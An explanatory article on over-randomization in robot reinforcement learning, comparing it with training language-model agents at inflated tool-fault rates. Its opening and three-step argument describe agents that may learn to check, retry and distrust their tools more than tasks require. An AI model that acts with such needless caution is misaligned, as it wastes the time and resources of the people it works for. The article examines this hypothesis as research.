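# Over-randomization and inflated fault rates in training: when robots and language-model agents learn too much caution

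## Background: randomized simulators, tool-using agents and injected faults

Engineers who train robots in simulation vary the simulator's physics to prepare the robot for a real world they cannot model exactly. If they vary it more than their uncertainty warrants, which is called over-randomization, the robot performs worse under real conditions, typically because it has learned to hedge against situations it rarely or never meets. A similar problem may arise in software agents built on language models. Developers now deliberately make tools fail while training these agents, at rates that look far higher than those of real tools, and the agents may learn to check, retry and distrust more than their work requires.

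### Reinforcement learning and domain randomization

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is the rule a robot or agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The policy attempts a task very many times, and each attempt from start to finish is called an episode. During an episode the policy collects reward, a number that the designer has defined to measure success, and the sum of the rewards is the return. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over the episodes the designer chose to supply.

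Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a small four-legged robot called the Minitaur to gallop and trot. At each step, the reward was the distance the robot had moved forward minus a small penalty for energy use. An episode ended after 1,000 steps (about six seconds), or as soon as the body tilted more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which counted as losing balance. Training took up to seven million steps, equivalent to nearly twelve hours of continuous running, all in a simulator. On the real machine, every fall could have caused damage, and someone would have had to set the robot upright.

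The main drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the mismatch between simulated and real physics. Tan and colleagues' first attempt at galloping produced a slow walk in the simulator, and the real Minitaur fell over immediately. Friction is a common cause of the gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, explains that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy sends motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. The review reports a consensus that more accurate simulators alone will not close the gap.

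Domain randomization is the usual supplement. The designer redraws the simulator's parameters from set ranges during training so that the policy works across all of them. At the start of each episode, Tan and colleagues drew the robot's mass from between 80% and 120% of its measured value, a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, and a sensor delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds. They also drew seven other quantities, including motor strength and battery voltage. The policy receives none of these values directly, so it has to find a gait that works across the whole range.

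Muratore and colleagues write the change as a formula. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with physical parameters ξ. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes J(θ, ξ) for one fixed ξ. Domain randomization maximizes

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where E is the average and p(ξ) is the distribution from which the simulator's parameters come. The designer picks p(ξ). Nothing in the formula ties it to the robot that will eventually run the policy.

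Tan and colleagues based their randomization ranges on measurements. The computer that ran the policy had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds, well inside their range. Their friction values are typical of the robot's rubber feet on carpet. They let inertia vary more widely than mass, from 50% to 150%, because they had measured the mass but only estimated the inertia. They generally used measured values plus small safety margins to avoid "overly conservative running gaits". A conservative policy gives up speed, precision or efficiency under normal conditions to stay safe under conditions it rarely or never meets. Lee (2026) gives the same warning more generally in a set of graduate lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*: "Broader is not always better". Roboticists have measured the resulting loss of performance.

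The technique is still commonly used. *MorFiC* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, uses the same friction range of 0.5 to 1.25, adds a push every 15 seconds and delays the robot's actions by up to six time steps. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) scales the masses of the robot's parts by factors of 0.8 to 1.3.

### Language-model agents and the ways their tools fail

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by acting and reading the results, whereas a plain chatbot answers once. Most of its actions are tool calls. A tool is an outside function that the model can invoke, such as a search engine or an airline's booking system. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as a pair consisting of the tool's name and the arguments to pass to it. Surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

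The terms used for the walking robot also apply to tool-using agents. The language model is the policy, since it chooses the next action based on everything so far (the user's request, the list of available tools, earlier results). An episode is one task. The reward typically comes at the end, when a program checks, for example, whether the refund the customer wanted is now in the shop's database.

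Tools fail in different ways, and the type of failure affects what an agent could learn from it. An explicit fault is one the agent can see, such as a request that times out, a service that refuses a request because it has received too many, or an error message indicating that a parameter no longer exists. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points to a benchmark that runs on live production servers, which return such refusals without anyone injecting them. It also describes agent software that catches explicit faults and passes them to the model as text.

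A silent fault is a wrong, stale or partial result that looks like a normal one. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, uses a criterion from earlier work, which is that the output has a valid format but wrong content, and no error appears. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, created such faults by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an element from a list or replacing a field. An agent can catch them only by noticing that a value is implausible or by making another call to check it. The negative stock count that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give as an example in *When Tools Fail* is obviously wrong, but an agent can't tell from the value alone that a stock count of 40 should be 25.

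Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears if the agent retries the call, and a persistent one lasts for the rest of the task. Zhu and colleagues combine this distinction with the first to get four cases, each with its own remedy.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A single timeout. Call again. | A service that answers "not found" every time. Switch to another tool, or stop and report if there is none. |
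| Silent | One corrupted reading. Notice it, then call again. | A source that is wrong on every call. Notice it, then use another source or stop. |

Retrying is the right response to transient faults but wastes calls on persistent ones. Checking a result that looks normal helps only with silent faults, because explicit faults are visible without a check. The kind of caution an agent learns could therefore depend on which faults it encounters most in training. An agent that encounters mostly timeouts might retry too many times, while one that encounters mostly corrupted values might verify results that were fine.

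Injected faults also differ in whether the tool call has already run when the agent reacts. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine kinds of failure, six explicit and three silent. The explicit failures stop the call from running, while the silent ones let it run and corrupt only what the agent reads back, so repeating the call after a silent failure could carry out the same action twice.

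### Why designers inject faults so often

Fault injection means deliberately replacing a tool's normal response with an error or a corrupted result. The practice is much older than language models. Kraishan traces it to research on dependable computing, and engineers who run large online services still cause controlled failures to find weak points before customers do. These tests don't themselves change how the system behaves, whereas faults injected during training shape the policy.

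Injecting faults during training is meant to address a mismatch between training and deployment. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train agents on stable, reliable tools and then deploy them on tools that return errors and truncated or misleading results. *PALADIN* (2025) also argues that existing training ignores tool failures and leaves policies brittle.

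Designers make faults more common in training than in real use because real faults are scarce, a problem that predates language-model agents. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers events, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, that can dominate the outcome but occur too seldom for a learning algorithm to estimate their effect. Suppose that one tool call in a thousand fails and that a task takes ten calls. About one episode in a hundred then contains a fault. If there are nine equally common kinds of fault, each kind occurs about once in 900 episodes.

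Even then, the agent learns to recover only if some of its recovery attempts succeed. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that an untrained model's attempts rarely include enough successful recoveries to learn from, so they supply hints about recovery during training. They also inject so many faults that each ordinary call has only a 60% chance of avoiding one, with a cap of five random faults per episode. They describe this setting as an intentionally severe stress test. Chen, Cai and colleagues begin with no faults and add disturbances as the model adapts, until up to half of its attempts at each task contain some, from tools or from confusing users. *PALADIN* injected failures into recorded tool-use episodes and had a stronger model write in the recovery, producing more than 50,000 worked examples.

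Raising the rate of rare events in a simulator need not distort what a policy learns. Frank and colleagues corrected for the higher rate with importance sampling, which weights each simulated step by how likely it is in reality relative to the simulator. If the true fault rate is p and the simulator's is q, a step with a fault gets weight p/q and a step without one gets (1 − p)/(1 − q). With a true rate of 1% and a simulated rate of 50%, each fault counts for 0.02 and each normal step for 1.98. The algorithm trains on many faults, but its weighted averages still reflect the true rate. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used this method in *FIRE* to decide where to place backup copies of services in case a server failed. They trained the policy in a simulator with frequent failures, then applied it where failures occur at their natural rate.

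The training objective of Chen, Cai and colleagues has no such weight for how often faults occur in deployment. Their method scores clean and disturbed attempts in separate groups and trains on both. The worry about overcautious agents comes from this kind of uncorrected excess of faults in training.

### The argument in three steps

Some terms make the worry easier to state. The fault rate is the probability that a single tool call fails. An inflated fault rate is a training fault rate well above the one the agent will meet in use. A prior is the probability assigned to something before the evidence of the present episode, and here it means the fault rate that a policy behaves as if it expects. The argument then runs:

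1. Agents train at fault rates well above those of real tools.
2. Policies absorb the rates they train on, so the agents carry an inflated prior into use.
3. Therefore the agents will check, retry and distrust too much.

Each step needs testing. The first can be tested by counting, but the rates being compared must use the same unit, because a rate per call differs greatly from a rate per episode.

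The second step could fail even if the first holds. A policy might learn to retry only after a timeout and otherwise carry on. An agent with that rule loses nothing while its tools work, however many timeouts it met in training. Such a rule is harder to apply to silent faults, because the agent has to decide whether to check before it knows that anything is wrong. A single task also does little to correct a bad prior. Ten clean calls in a row have a probability of about 0.90 if the fault rate is 1% and about 0.35 if it is 10%, so they are only weak evidence that the tools are reliable.

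The third step needs a standard for "too much". A check is excessive only when its expected benefit at the real fault rate doesn't justify the time and other resources it takes. A check that takes a fraction of a second may be worth making before an irreversible payment, even if faults are very rare. If agents trust their tools too readily before this training, some added distrust would be an improvement.

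Zhou and colleagues describe the difference between clean benchmarks and real deployment for tool-using agents as a sim-to-real gap, a term roboticists use for the difference between a simulator and real hardware. They compare noisy text to sensor noise, temporary service errors to mismatched motors, and unneeded tools to physical clutter. They also borrow domain randomization from robotics for a training recipe called ToolRL-DR, which varies only the text an agent reads before it acts, such as the user's wording and the tools' names and descriptions. They deliberately left execution errors out of training to test whether robustness would carry over to them, so ToolRL-DR does not involve inflated fault rates.

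Randomizing a robot's friction and injecting random tool faults are less alike than the shared name suggests. Friction is drawn from a range of values, and in most work, as Muratore and colleagues note, one draw lasts a whole episode. A random tool fault happens with some probability, and *Bench2Robust* makes a fresh draw for every ordinary call. Randomizing friction too widely trains the robot on floors it will never walk on, whereas training with an inflated fault rate can include only realistic failures but make them happen too often.

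## What over-randomization costs in robotics

Roboticists measure how much randomization hurts performance by training the same robot with different randomization ranges and comparing how fast or how accurately it moves. In studies that give figures, ranges wider than the robot needed reduced its speed by about 10 to 20 percent or raised its tracking error by about a third. Too little randomization often hurt performance more. For example, the racing-drone policies that scored highest in a single fixed simulator barely got through the course on real drones.

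### A quadruped that did not need it

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot, the Laikago, to walk, trot and pace (a gait in which both legs on one side swing together). Their policies were trained with no randomization and worked on the real robot without further adaptation, which other researchers had found necessary for the same model of robot.

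They then trained trotting policies with randomization, varying mass from 80% to 120% of its default, inertia from 50% to 150%, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. They also varied the stiffness of the motor control, which sets how hard a motor pulls toward its target angle. The top trotting speed fell 18%, from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in the simulator and on the robot.

The Laikago needed little of the extra tolerance. The manufacturer's figure for its body mass is typically off by less than 5 percent, and its real delay is usually below 4 milliseconds. On the real robot, a trotting policy trained without randomization already coped with 10 extra kilograms and with 16 milliseconds of delay.

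Xie and colleagues also measured how randomization affected robustness. They increased one disturbance at a time until the simulated robot could no longer keep its balance for ten seconds. The table gives the average limits, with standard deviations, for three pacing policies trained without randomization and three trained with it.

| Limit of what the pacing policies tolerated | No randomization | Randomization |
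|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 ± 2 ms | 38 ± 2 ms |
| Added mass | 18 ± 0 kg | 9 ± 4 kg |
| Steady sideways push | 22 ± 0 N | 13 ± 5 N |
| Lowest workable motor stiffness (lower is better) | 24 ± 2 Nm/rad | 30 ± 2 Nm/rad |
| Uphill slope | 4 ± 0° | 4 ± 1° |
| Downhill slope | 7 ± 0° | 9 ± 1° |

The policies became three times as tolerant of delay, but the Laikago has very little delay. They lost half their tolerance for added mass and about 40 percent of their tolerance for pushes. Mass and motor stiffness were both randomized in training, so randomizing a parameter did not reliably make the policy more tolerant of changes in it.

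These pacing policies were flawed from the start, however, because Xie and colleagues had deliberately withheld the robot's own velocity from them to copy a design choice in the earlier work. None of them worked on the real robot, where they tended to fall sideways. Pacing policies trained with the velocity reading and without randomization withstood a push of 43 newtons in simulation, so omitting the reading reduced push tolerance more than randomization did. The table therefore describes flawed policies in a simulator, though it does show that randomization failed to repair the flaw.

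Randomization did help the same robot tolerate delay. Policies trained with no randomization failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds and everything else fixed, and it withstood 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real Laikago. A robot with slow electronics would need that tolerance, and Xie and colleagues give the Minitaur, the small quadruped that Tan and colleagues trained, as an example.

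### Narrow, reference and wide ranges on a humanoid

Finding where the cost begins requires comparing more than one set of randomization ranges. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. It reports the root-mean-square error between the robot's actual and commanded speeds. The table shows some of the ranges and the resulting error in forward speed.

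| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part, relative to default | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.3452 m/s | 0.2013 m/s | 0.2651 m/s |

The wide ranges raised the error by 32 percent over the reference ranges, an increase Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behavior. The narrow ranges raised it by 71 percent, so an engineer unsure of the right width for this robot would have done better to choose wide ranges than narrow ones. The width made little difference to sideways walking or turning.

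These errors probably come from simulation, because the reference figure of 0.2013 is identical to the one Cha and colleagues report for policies they trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested in another, MuJoCo. If so, MuJoCo stood in for the real world, and the narrow policy presumably did badly because its training did not cover the differences between the two simulators. Three settings on one robot suggest that the best width lies somewhere between the extremes, but they cannot locate it precisely.

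### Eighteen tasks and no steady trend

The best width could still depend heavily on the task. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly, although only in simulation, on 18 standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk and spinning an object with a robotic finger. They trained policies with three quite different algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2), each with no randomization and at four levels of randomization. Mass varied by 15% either way at the narrow level, 20% at the moderate level and 30% at the broad level, and from 50% to 180% of its default at the extensive level. Damping, friction, motor strength and limb length varied too.

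They then tested the policies on two fixed sets of 15 simulated environments. One set stayed near the default physics, with masses within 15% of normal. The other was shifted, with masses 15% to 30% above or below normal.

Near the default physics, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, and widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. This fits the humanoid result. However, the narrow policies had an advantage because this test used exactly the ranges they were trained on.

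More surprisingly, the broad and extensive policies did not consistently outperform the narrow and moderate ones in the shifted test, even though the broad and extensive training ranges included the test conditions and the narrow ranges excluded them entirely. On the finger-spinning task, the narrow policies did well in conditions outside their training range. Training on a range that covers the real robot therefore does not guarantee good performance on it, and is not always necessary.

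Broader randomization lowered performance for some combinations of algorithm and task and improved it for others, and no algorithm consistently gained or lost more than the rest. Hamed and colleagues tested only the best policy from each set of training runs, which could hide some of the harm. If wide ranges make training less reliable, an engineer who trains only one policy would see worse results than they did.

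### Racing drones at four levels of randomization

Real flights show the effect more clearly, because drone racing rewards speed directly. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly a 3-inch and a 5-inch racing drone around a figure-eight course of seven gates. They estimated each drone's physical parameters from manual flights, then randomly varied those parameters in simulation by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one policy per drone without randomization, and one general policy whose ranges covered both drones. Each policy made three real flights of 12 seconds on a battery that started full and ended nearly empty. The table gives the average over the three flights.

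| Randomization | 3-inch: gates passed | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates passed | 5-inch: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 38.7 | 7.1 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 35.3 | 6.5 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
| General policy | 31.0 | 6.4 | 46.0 | 7.8 |

The policies trained without randomization scored highest in the unvaried simulator, with average rewards of 79 on the 3-inch drone and 99 on the 5-inch one, compared with 60 and 74 for the policies trained with 30% randomization. On the real drones, the policies trained without randomization soon began to miss gates, so choosing a policy by its score in that simulator would have meant choosing one that failed.

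The drones failed without randomization and finished with 10%. Going from 10% to 30% slowed the 3-inch drone by about 10% and the 5-inch drone by about 19%, but it also cut the 5-inch drone's simulated crash rate from 1.5% to 0.1%. Whether the lower speed is worth it depends on how much harm a crash would do, and it might be for an expensive drone flying near people.

The number of gates passed follows the trend less closely. The 5-inch drone passed slightly more gates at 20% than at 10%, although it flew more slowly. Ferede and colleagues conclude that their reward did not quite match the goal of short lap times, because the policies kept away from the edges of the gates. Each row also reports only one trained policy per drone, so another training run could have given somewhat different figures.

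Wider randomization does not always make a policy slower. The general policy's ranges were in many respects far wider than 30%, yet on the 5-inch drone it was faster than the 30% policy and passed more gates. The way the parameters varied together may explain this. In training the general policy, Ferede and colleagues kept the effects of the four motors similar, whereas their percentage scheme scaled each parameter separately and could produce drones with four badly mismatched motors. Lee warns in the lecture notes that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong lessons. If that happened here, the 30% policy performed worse because it had trained on drones that nobody would build.

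### What the Minitaur gave up and gained

Tan and colleagues measured both the benefits and drawbacks of randomization on the Minitaur. For each training condition, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three that did best in simulation and ran each three times on the robot. Their "randomization" included both the varied physical parameters and random shoves of 130 to 220 newtons, which struck the simulated robot every 1.2 seconds.

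The first test ran controllers in simulators that varied one physical parameter at a time across ten values. Controllers trained with randomization had a lower average return, and their returns varied less. Those trained without it reached a higher peak return, but their return could drop sharply when, for example, the robot's inertia differed from its training value.

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over the randomized simulators, but the lower average came from tests that left all the other parameters at their defaults. The test robots were therefore closer to the standard Minitaur than the training robots had been, and the test description mentions no pushes. The controllers performed below their potential in conditions milder than those they had trained for, as conservative policies do.

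On the real robot, the ranking reversed. Randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns, whichever set of sensor readings the controller used. The best group combined randomization with a small set of readings, and in all nine of its runs the robot trotted more than three meters and stayed upright to the end.

Randomization could not replace a good simulator, though. Controllers trained with random shoves in the original simulator, which had no realistic motor model and no delay, still performed poorly on the robot. Tan and colleagues concluded that randomization is "not a free meal" and should be used only where necessary.

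### Training with a failing leg in every episode

The experiments so far varied the physics of a working robot. The closest robotic parallel to an inflated fault rate is training a robot with broken parts and then running it with intact ones. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. At the start of every training episode, they picked one leg at random and multiplied its motor output by a factor k. The leg is dead when k is 0, normal when k is 1, and stronger than normal when k is above 1.

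In the version with uniform randomization, k was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.5, so the leg was within 10 percent of normal strength in only about 13 percent of episodes and at half strength or less in a third of them. The baseline policy trained only on an undamaged robot. Okamoto and colleagues tested both policies on an undamaged robot and on one with a leg at 0 to 50 percent of its strength. They repeated the training five times and ran 100 trials each time.

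The policy trained with uniform faults did worse than the baseline on the undamaged robot, which is the loss of clean performance that people worry about in language-model agents. But it also did worse on the damaged robot, even though it had trained with damaged legs throughout and the baseline never had. An overcautious policy should at least outperform the baseline when a fault occurs, so this one more likely failed to learn the task properly than learned too much caution.

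The effect of heavy fault training probably depended on the order in which the policy met the faults, as well as on how many it met. Okamoto and colleagues also tried curricula, which change the difficulty during training. The best one started with one leg completely disabled and restored its strength as the robot's returns improved. Policies trained this way earned more reward and walked farther than both the baseline and policies trained with uniform randomization.

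In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), Gravina, Rossini and colleagues train the Kyon, a 68-kilogram quadruped, with a motor fault in every episode, but their set-up differs from uniform randomization in ways that could matter. The fault begins at a random moment in the episode, so the robot also practices walking with all its motors working. The policy receives a history of the robot's sensor readings and learns to infer from it whether a joint has failed. A reward for good standing posture applies only while every joint works. A policy trained this way can, at least in principle, walk normally until it detects a fault, like a language-model agent that retries only after a timeout.

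### Where randomization cost little or paid off

Other studies found that randomization barely reduced performance, or that it was necessary. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization averaged 2.6 meters per second in simulation, slightly slower than the randomized one, and survived about as often. In real-world tests, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations, and the bicycle fell immediately.

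*GzDRL* (2026) reports that randomization slightly lowered reward during training but raised it by more in later tests. The task was to balance an inverted pendulum on a flying quadrotor. One policy trained with mass, inertia and motor response times randomized within 10% of their defaults, and the other trained with fixed values. The randomized policy earned an average reward of 398 during training, against 428 for the fixed one. In 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, it averaged 643 against 440, though rewards differed a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 176 and 232. This test naturally favors the policy that trained on varied physics, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on one well-measured quadrotor.

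The case for wide variation looks strongest for what a robot sees. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Models trained on clean simulated scenes had low success rates in the real world. Varying the background, lighting, table clutter, table height or camera position raised those rates. Camera position and table height helped most, and combining the variations helped further. For some variations, redrawing the values every video frame instead of once per episode added roughly another 3 to 8 percent.

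This evidence doesn't apply directly to randomized physics. A cup needs the same grip under a bright lamp as under a dim one, so a policy loses little by learning to ignore the light. But a heavier robot may need a different gait.

Hamed and colleagues cite OpenAI's well-known robot hand, which worked on a Rubik's Cube in 2019, as an example of automatic domain randomization. In this technique, a curriculum sets the randomization ranges during training, instead of a person fixing them beforehand. The hand is one of the technique's successes, but like the failing-leg experiment, it also suggests that the final width of a range does not fully describe what a policy trained on.

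Experiments with the humanoid TOCABI are the most direct evidence that a robot can become more robust without losing precision. Besides ordinary randomization, Cha and colleagues tried adding disturbing forces at the robot's joints. A small neural network generated the forces from the robot's current state, with new random weights each episode. They disturbed only half of the simulated robots. In the MuJoCo test, the error in forward speed was 0.134 meters per second, compared with 0.201 with the reference ranges. Errors in backward and sideways speed were also lower, but the error in turning was slightly higher.

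The same policies were also more robust. Cha and colleagues changed the real robot's feet, added batteries and had it walk across a soft gym mat 6 centimeters thick. The robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization and stayed up with every policy trained with the new method. So the loss of precision that comes with robustness is not fixed, and part of it may come from a poor choice of disturbances.

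### Three different errors

"Too much randomization" can refer to at least three mistakes, and most of the experiments contain more than one of them.

**The ranges are too wide.** The drone flights come closest to isolating this mistake. Ferede and colleagues kept the parameters and their estimates the same and changed only the percentage by which they varied them, and the drones got slower as it rose from 10 to 30. The humanoid comparison isolates the mistake less well. Delays cannot be negative, so widening their range from 0–5 to 0–15 milliseconds also raised the average delay in training from 2.5 to 7.5 milliseconds. Some of the extra error could come from training with longer delays rather than more variable ones.

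**The randomized parameter doesn't matter.** Here the engineer varies a parameter that is already well known or hardly affects the real robot. Xie and colleagues describe the Laikago's delay this way and blame the unneeded tolerance to delay for the pacing policies' losses elsewhere. That is plausible, but they randomized four parameters together in that experiment, so one of the others could also be responsible. Their experiment with delay alone shows that randomizing delay can be well worth doing when the delay is real.

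**The ranges have the wrong center.** A range can be narrow and cover an important parameter but still be centered on the wrong value. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes three unsafe results for a walking robot. If the ranges overestimate the payload, the robot lifts its body too high and can tip over. If they underestimate it, the robot crouches, which strains its joints and makes its feet more likely to hit things. If they overestimate friction, the robot relies on grip it doesn't have and slips. A wrong center can therefore make a robot reckless as easily as cautious, and training for a heavier load than it will carry is not automatically safe.

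Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, show how much the choice of distribution can matter. They trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, in one simulator and tested them in another. They started with a default distribution for masses, damping and gravity, then adjusted its means and variances according to how well the resulting policies did in the second simulator. Average performance rose by 102 percent for Hopper and 80 percent for Walker, and the smallest gains in five repetitions were 28 and 19 percent. Because they adjusted means and variances together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

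An inflated fault rate most resembles the third error. Like a delay, a fault rate cannot fall below zero, so a designer who injects more faults raises the average as well as the variety.

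## Why wide randomization makes policies cautious

Wide randomization can make a robot slower in three ways. A policy that cannot identify its current conditions has to use one behavior for all of them. An objective that scores only the worst condition rewards caution, however rare that condition is. And a wider range makes the task harder to learn, so a slow policy may be undertrained. Memory can help a policy identify its conditions and adapt to them.

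### One gait for two floors

Domain randomization maximizes the average of the return J(θ, ξ) over the training distribution p(ξ). Suppose a walking robot can meet a grippy floor or a slippery one, and has two gaits. The fast gait covers 10 meters per episode on the grippy floor but falls at once on the slippery one. The slow gait covers 7 meters on either. The policy cannot sense the floor, so it must use the same gait on both. If a share s of the training episodes take place on slippery floors, the average distances are

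fast gait: 10(1 − s)

slow gait: 7

The fast gait is better as long as s, the share of slippery floors, is below 0.3. If 5% of real floors are slippery, it averages 9.5 meters, and training at that share would select it. If an engineer makes half of the training floors slippery, the fast gait's average drops to 5 meters. Training then correctly selects the slow gait, which is better on the simulator's mix of floors but averages 2.5 meters less per episode on real floors.

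Inflating the share of slippery floors does no harm here until the share crosses the threshold. Training with 20%, four times the true share, still produces the fast gait.

Widening a range can also produce caution even if its center stays the same. Suppose the robot will only ever walk on ordinary floors, where the fast gait covers 10 meters. The engineer adds slippery floors and extra-grippy floors, so that each of the three kinds makes up a third of training. The fast gait covers almost no distance on slippery floors, and extra grip doesn't help it because the motors already limit its speed. It therefore averages 6.7 meters, against 7 for the slow gait. Widening favors caution when the fast gait loses more on the worse floors than it gains on the better ones. If the added conditions were ones where the slow gait failed, such as deep gravel that a robot can cross only at speed, widening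 would favor the fast gait.

### Training for the worst condition

Some designers don't want the best average. They maximize the return in the worst condition:

J_worst(θ) = min J(θ, ξ), over all ξ in Ξ,

where Ξ is the set of conditions the designer allows. The distribution p(ξ) has dropped out of the formula. The fast gait scores 0 and the slow gait scores 7, whether slippery floors make up half of all floors or one in a million. Only removing slippery floors from Ξ would change the choice.

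Designers often approximate the minimum by training an adversary, a second policy whose reward is the negative of the robot's. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, describe a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary hides the bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and the robot decides whether to try without knowing where the bowl is. A failed attempt carries a penalty. In real use the bowl would always be in an unlocked cabinet, so the robot should always try. But the adversary does best by sometimes using the locked cabinet, and the robot's best reply then includes not trying. Lanier and colleagues therefore argue that specifying too broad a set of conditions makes an agent "too cautious".

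A compromise between the average and the minimum is to average over only the worst few percent of conditions. *EPOpt*, a training method that Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, does this. If the robot above trains on only the worst tenth of its episodes, it switches to the slow gait when 3% of floors are slippery instead of 30%, so the frequency of slippery floors still matters, but much less.

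Worst-case training doesn't have to hurt performance if the adversary is weak enough. Vinitsky and colleagues trained three simulated robots against adversaries that could add at most a quarter of the robot's maximum motor command. They tested the robots over a range of masses and friction levels. Training against a group of five adversaries raised average reward by 71% for a one-legged hopper, 12% for a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah and 2% for a four-legged robot called Ant. These are averages across the range of masses and friction levels, so they don't rule out a loss under the default conditions.

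A designer can also end up giving the worst cases more weight while still maximizing an average. Ortega, Wang and colleagues point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that a policy can become sensitive to risk when how often each condition appears depends on how well the policy does in it. Repeatedly adding episodes of whatever the policy fails at therefore makes it more cautious.

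### Slow because undertrained

A policy can also be slow or clumsy because training has not found a good behavior yet. The clearest cases come from randomizing something that should not affect behavior. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Slaoui, Clements and colleagues randomized the background color in Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The same pushes balance the pole whatever the color, so the policy does not have to compromise between colors.

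A policy trained with background colors drawn from an eighth of all colors still learned more slowly than one trained on a white background. With half of all colors, the policy also reached a lower score in the same number of training steps. In a car-racing game with every color allowed, the randomized policy failed to learn to drive.

Slaoui and colleagues also trained another policy on a single background, penalizing differences between the network's internal features for an image and for a recolored copy. That policy learned both tasks and did well across the other colors. This showed that a good policy existed and that the failure of ordinary randomization came from the training.

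The Half Cheetah experiment of Vinitsky and colleagues is harder to interpret, because friction does affect how a robot should run. During training, they multiplied the robot's friction by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9 and its torso mass by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They tested the policy over the same ranges. It earned an average reward of 3,864, while a policy trained without randomization earned 5,659. The policy trained with randomization did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere.

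Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that optimization difficulties were partly responsible for the randomized policy's lower performance. They had suspected the training objective, because maximizing average performance lets a policy do worse in some conditions to do better in others. Such a trade should still raise the average, though, and here the average was 32% lower. A policy that scored much higher existed, so randomized training must have failed to find it.

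The original friction range did not include the normal value, so the robot had never trained at normal friction. Changing the range to 0.5 to 1.5, which is slightly wider but centered on the normal value, made the randomized policy the most robust of those compared, so the width of the range was not the problem either.

Three comparisons help to identify why a policy is slow.

| | Compromise on the average | Worst-case objective | Undertraining |
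|---|---|---|---|
| Average return over the training conditions | As high as any policy with the same inputs can reach | Possibly below that of a bolder policy | Below what another policy can reach |
| Bad conditions become rarer in training | The policy becomes bolder once they are rare enough | No change until they disappear | No predictable change |
| Training becomes longer or better | Stays cautious | Stays cautious | Improves |

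Scoring the policy in its own training simulator is the easiest of these tests, because it needs no real robot. If the policy does poorly even in the simulator's harsh conditions, that is another sign of undertraining, as with the four-legged robot that Okamoto and colleagues trained with randomly weakened legs.

### What a policy with memory can do

The robot on two floors had to compromise because it could not tell them apart. If its policy has a memory of recent movements and sensor readings, the robot can take a few careful steps, detect whether its feet slip, and then choose a gait. Suppose this test reduces the distance covered by half a meter and always identifies the floor correctly. The robot then covers 9.5 meters on the grippy floor and 6.5 on the slippery one.

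When half of the training floors are slippery, testing the floor averages 8 meters, always walking slowly averages 7, and always walking fast averages 5, so training selects the policy that tests. Only 5% of real floors are slippery, and on those real floors overall the policy averages 9.35 meters, slightly less than the 9.5 meters from always walking fast, which is still the best choice. With memory, training on the wrong distribution loses 0.15 meters, compared with 2.5 meters without it.

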